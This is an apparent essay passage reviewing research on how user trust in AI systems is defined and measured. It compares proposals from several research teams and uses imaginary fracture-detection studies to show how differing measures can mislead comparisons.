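In *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems*, Bach, Khan and colleagues reviewed the definitions, influences and measures of trust in 23 empirical studies. They favour choosing a definition that fits the context, which is sensible for a single study. A team testing fracture software may care mainly about whether doctors expect it to be accurate, while a team testing a companion chatbot may need to know whether users think it cares about them.

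Letting the definition of trust vary by context makes it hard to compare contexts. If researchers ask doctors about accuracy and chatbot users about care, they can't conclude that people trust chatbots more than medical software. It also lets a team that measures competence, willingness and agreement decide which one "fits the context" after seeing which one improved. Researchers can reduce this risk by publishing their choice of definition and measure before they collect data.

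Benk and colleagues propose something more ambitious than a choice among existing definitions. They want theories for particular kinds of interaction between people and AI. As they point out, older research on automation mostly concerned operators who supervised machines doing well-defined tasks at work. A person who asks a website to recommend a holiday, or who drives with an AI system and shares control of the car, is in a different position. In the preprint they suggest three steps:

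1. Classify interactions by the user's abilities and expectations, the type of system, and the goal and risks of using it.
2. Find out which existing theories and questionnaires work for each kind of interaction.
3. Develop and test new theories where the existing ones don't work.

The second step could prevent many misleading comparisons. Benk and colleagues ask, for example, why Jian and colleagues' questionnaire should be a good measure of how trust recovers after a mistake for both shoppers and people who work alongside an AI system. They know of no systematic attempt to answer such questions. They also reject a quicker alternative from Thornton and colleagues, who advise designers to creatively combine parts of several models to suit their context and compare this approach to alchemy. Benk and colleagues worry that other teams could not reproduce the results of such combinations.

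Benk and colleagues acknowledge that developing separate theories for separate contexts would take a lot of time and money. The technology may change before the theories are ready. For example, a theory of trust in chatbots that only answer questions may not suit chatbots that also book flights and send emails. Another risk is that each kind of interaction will end up with its own theory and questionnaire, leaving the field as fragmented as before. Benk and colleagues also recommend uniform measurement tools for comparing cultures, which is hard to reconcile with separate theories unless some questions stay the same everywhere and others vary.

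### Better reporting, tested on the three studies

Vereschak and colleagues offer 16 guidelines for experiments in which people make decisions with help from AI. The table groups them by the part of the experiment they concern.

| Part of the experiment | What researchers should do |
|---|---|
| Definition | Define trust clearly; keep it apart from related terms such as confidence and reliance |
| Participants | Record their expertise and experience; measure their self-confidence; recruit more people than is usual in human-computer interaction |
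| Task | Consider different ways of presenting the advice; give participants something to lose; check whether they are likely to behave realistically |
| Procedure | Control what participants expect at the start; prefer interactions over a long period |
| Numerical measures | Prefer established questionnaires that cover the key elements of trust; report their statistical properties; call behaviour a "trust-related" measure; prefer behavioural measures that take the system's precision into account |
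| Interviews and similar methods | Report them more rigorously; try methods that the field has neglected, such as asking people to describe critical incidents |

Some of these remedies are easy to apply, since a team needs only a few sentences to define trust and explain why its measure fits the definition. Others are expensive, because a study that follows many doctors for months costs far more than an hour-long online study. The guideline on questionnaires is also hard to follow at present, because the most popular established questionnaire doesn't cover vulnerability.

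If the teams in the three imaginary studies had followed the guidelines on terminology, the first would have reported a rise in perceived competence, the second no change in willingness to depend, and the third a fall in a trust-related behaviour. Nobody would then have had a reason to average the three figures.

The guideline on the system's precision would improve the third result further. Suppose each doctor judged 100 X-rays, the software was right about 80 of them, and agreement fell from 90 to 84 answers. The table shows that this drop could have opposite meanings.

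| | Without the explanation | With it, if doctors reject more wrong answers | With it, if doctors reject more right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 78 | 78 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Agreement with the software | 90 | 84 | 84 |
| Correct final decisions | 86 | 92 | 80 |

The explanation succeeds in the middle case and does harm in the last. A team that reports only agreement can't tell these two cases apart, whatever it calls the measure.

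Reporting would not explain why the three teams found different effects, though. The first team may have tested junior doctors and the third team senior ones. To find out, researchers would have to take all three measures from the same people in a new study. If the effects were again +0.4, 0.0 and −0.3, the different measures would be the likely explanation. If all three measures rose by about 0.4, the earlier results probably differed because of the teams' participants or some other detail. A study with an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 would need about 350 doctors, more than seven times the median sample in the review by Vereschak and colleagues.

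The guidelines therefore work well against misleading averages but less well against unexplained differences. They also can't correct older studies unless the researchers kept participants' individual answers and are willing to share them.

### Measuring something other than trust

In *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, Benk and colleagues question whether a trust score is worth having. If doctors give one explanation a 5 out of 7 and another a 6, it isn't clear what the extra point means or what a designer should do about it. They also borrow an example about self-driving cars to argue that a score can't mean the same thing when a failure would make the passenger late as when it would kill her.

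They offer two very different ways forward. The first is to measure more. Researchers would list everyone who deals with the AI system in a hospital, such as doctors, patients and engineers, measure trust in each interaction at several points in time, and combine the results into an overall figure. This would include people whom most experiments ignore, but the overall figure has the same weakness as the average of the three studies. If emergency doctors and radiologists in one hospital rate their trust at 6 and patients rate theirs at 3, the average is the same as in a hospital where all three groups answer 5, though only the first hospital has a problem with patients' trust. Benk and colleagues suggest that designers should look for the interactions with low trust, which is good advice, but designers can follow it without calculating the overall figure.

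Their second proposal is to stop trying to define and measure trust, and instead measure things that help people deal with AI well. These include the usefulness of explanations and *critiquing*, in which a user challenges the system's answer and gets a response. They imagine a patient who doubts that his hand is broken because it is neither painful nor swollen. The doctor replies that such a small fracture might not cause swelling, and shows him the marked X-ray and similar images from other patients. Researchers could count the exchanges, time how long the patient and doctor take to agree, and measure changes in the patient's confidence in the competence of the doctor and the software.

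These measures are more concrete than a trust score, but they also need interpretation. A long discussion might mean that the patient is confused or thinking carefully. His confidence in the competence of the doctor and software is also very close to perceived trustworthiness, so the proposal brings back some of what it was meant to avoid.

In their preprint, Benk and colleagues suggest more cautious options for researchers who can't wait for better theories. These researchers could use reliance as their main numerical measure and explore trust through interviews. Or they could drop numerical measures of trust entirely, or state that their findings are exploratory and should not guide the design of high-risk systems.

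Reliance has the clearest practical value of these, even though researchers have no agreed way to score it. But if they focused on reliance, they would know less about people's reasons, and so couldn't tell a doctor like Rask, who follows the software only under orders, from one who believes in it.

### Living with several concepts

Other researchers doubt that agreement is possible or even desirable. Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemologies of trust*, drew on a discussion among the heads of research institutes at George Washington University. They argue that the lack of an agreed definition of "trustworthy AI" comes from different views of the world, and is not a technical gap that better work could fill. They describe four such views:

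- *Technocratic*: trust is a matter of measurement.
- *Relational*: trust concerns people's agency and the social contract between them.
- *Critical*: talk of trust has to be set against questions of power.
- *Pragmatic*: trust comes from everyday checking.

Broniatowski and colleagues call trust a *boundary object*, a term that Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced in 1989 for something that several groups can use together although each understands it differently. Star and Griesemer studied a museum of zoology in California, where the director and trappers could cooperate even though a dead animal might be a scientific specimen to the director and a source of income to the trapper who brought it in.

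*Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, by Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, makes a similar proposal and follows it. Experts in four disciplines each wrote a part, and the paper leaves the differences between their views in place. The sociological part applies the idea of interpersonal trust to a user's trust in a chatbot. The philosophical part concludes that speaking of trust in AI is misleading and that "reliance" is the better word. The computer scientists look for measurable properties but concede that no set of metrics captures trust completely. The legal part treats trust as something the European Union wants to create so that its market for AI will work.

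Pluralism also has a philosophical defense that doesn't depend on AI. In *The Conditions of Trust*, Pope (2024) argues that attempts to state exactly what trust requires run into counterexamples, while other standard accounts fail to explain trust's role in social life. He defends *pragmatic pluralism* instead.

Pluralism seems right as a description of how people use the word "trust", but it does little by itself to solve the problem of combining the three studies. A reviewer who accepts perceived competence, willingness and agreement as legitimate kinds of trust still can't average them. Shared specimens were only part of what made the museum work. Its director also gave collectors standard instructions for preserving animals and recording where they had found them. This agreement on labelling let people interpret the specimens differently. Trust researchers could similarly let definitions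 vary while standardising how they record what they asked and what participants did.

One objection to this whole discussion is that other sciences have done well without settling their concepts. Biologists have argued for generations about what a species is. Some define it by which animals can breed with one another and others by common ancestry, so they can count different numbers of species in the same group of birds. They have still learned a great deal about birds. Physicists also built useful thermometers long before they had a good theory of heat.

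The objection is a good reason to continue research on trust without waiting for everyone to agree on a definition. But biologists can recount the same specimens under another definition, and physicists could put two thermometers in the same water to work out how to convert between their scales. Researchers on trust have seldom done anything comparable. They could give the same people several questionnaires about the same system, although a conversion that works for doctors using fracture-detection software might not work for teenagers using chatbots.

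Disagreement about definitions does no harm in many cases. If a team randomly assigns doctors to one of two explanations and asks both groups the same questions, it can learn which explanation produces higher ratings, even if a critic says the questions measure perceived competence instead of trust. The definition also doesn't matter much when different measures agree. If all three teams had found an effect of about +0.4, a hospital could have used the explanation to encourage doctors to adopt good software without deciding which team had measured trust. And a hospital that wants to know whether the software reduces missed fractures can count them without defining trust at all.

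The disagreement over what trust means does harm when people compare scores that look alike but measure different things. A hospital might have to choose between two fracture tools, one with an average trust score of 5.8 out of 7 and the other with 5.1. The first company may have asked doctors whether its software seemed competent, and the second whether they would discharge a patient based on its result. Doctors would be much less likely to answer 7 to the second question, so they could easily depend more on the tool with the lower score.
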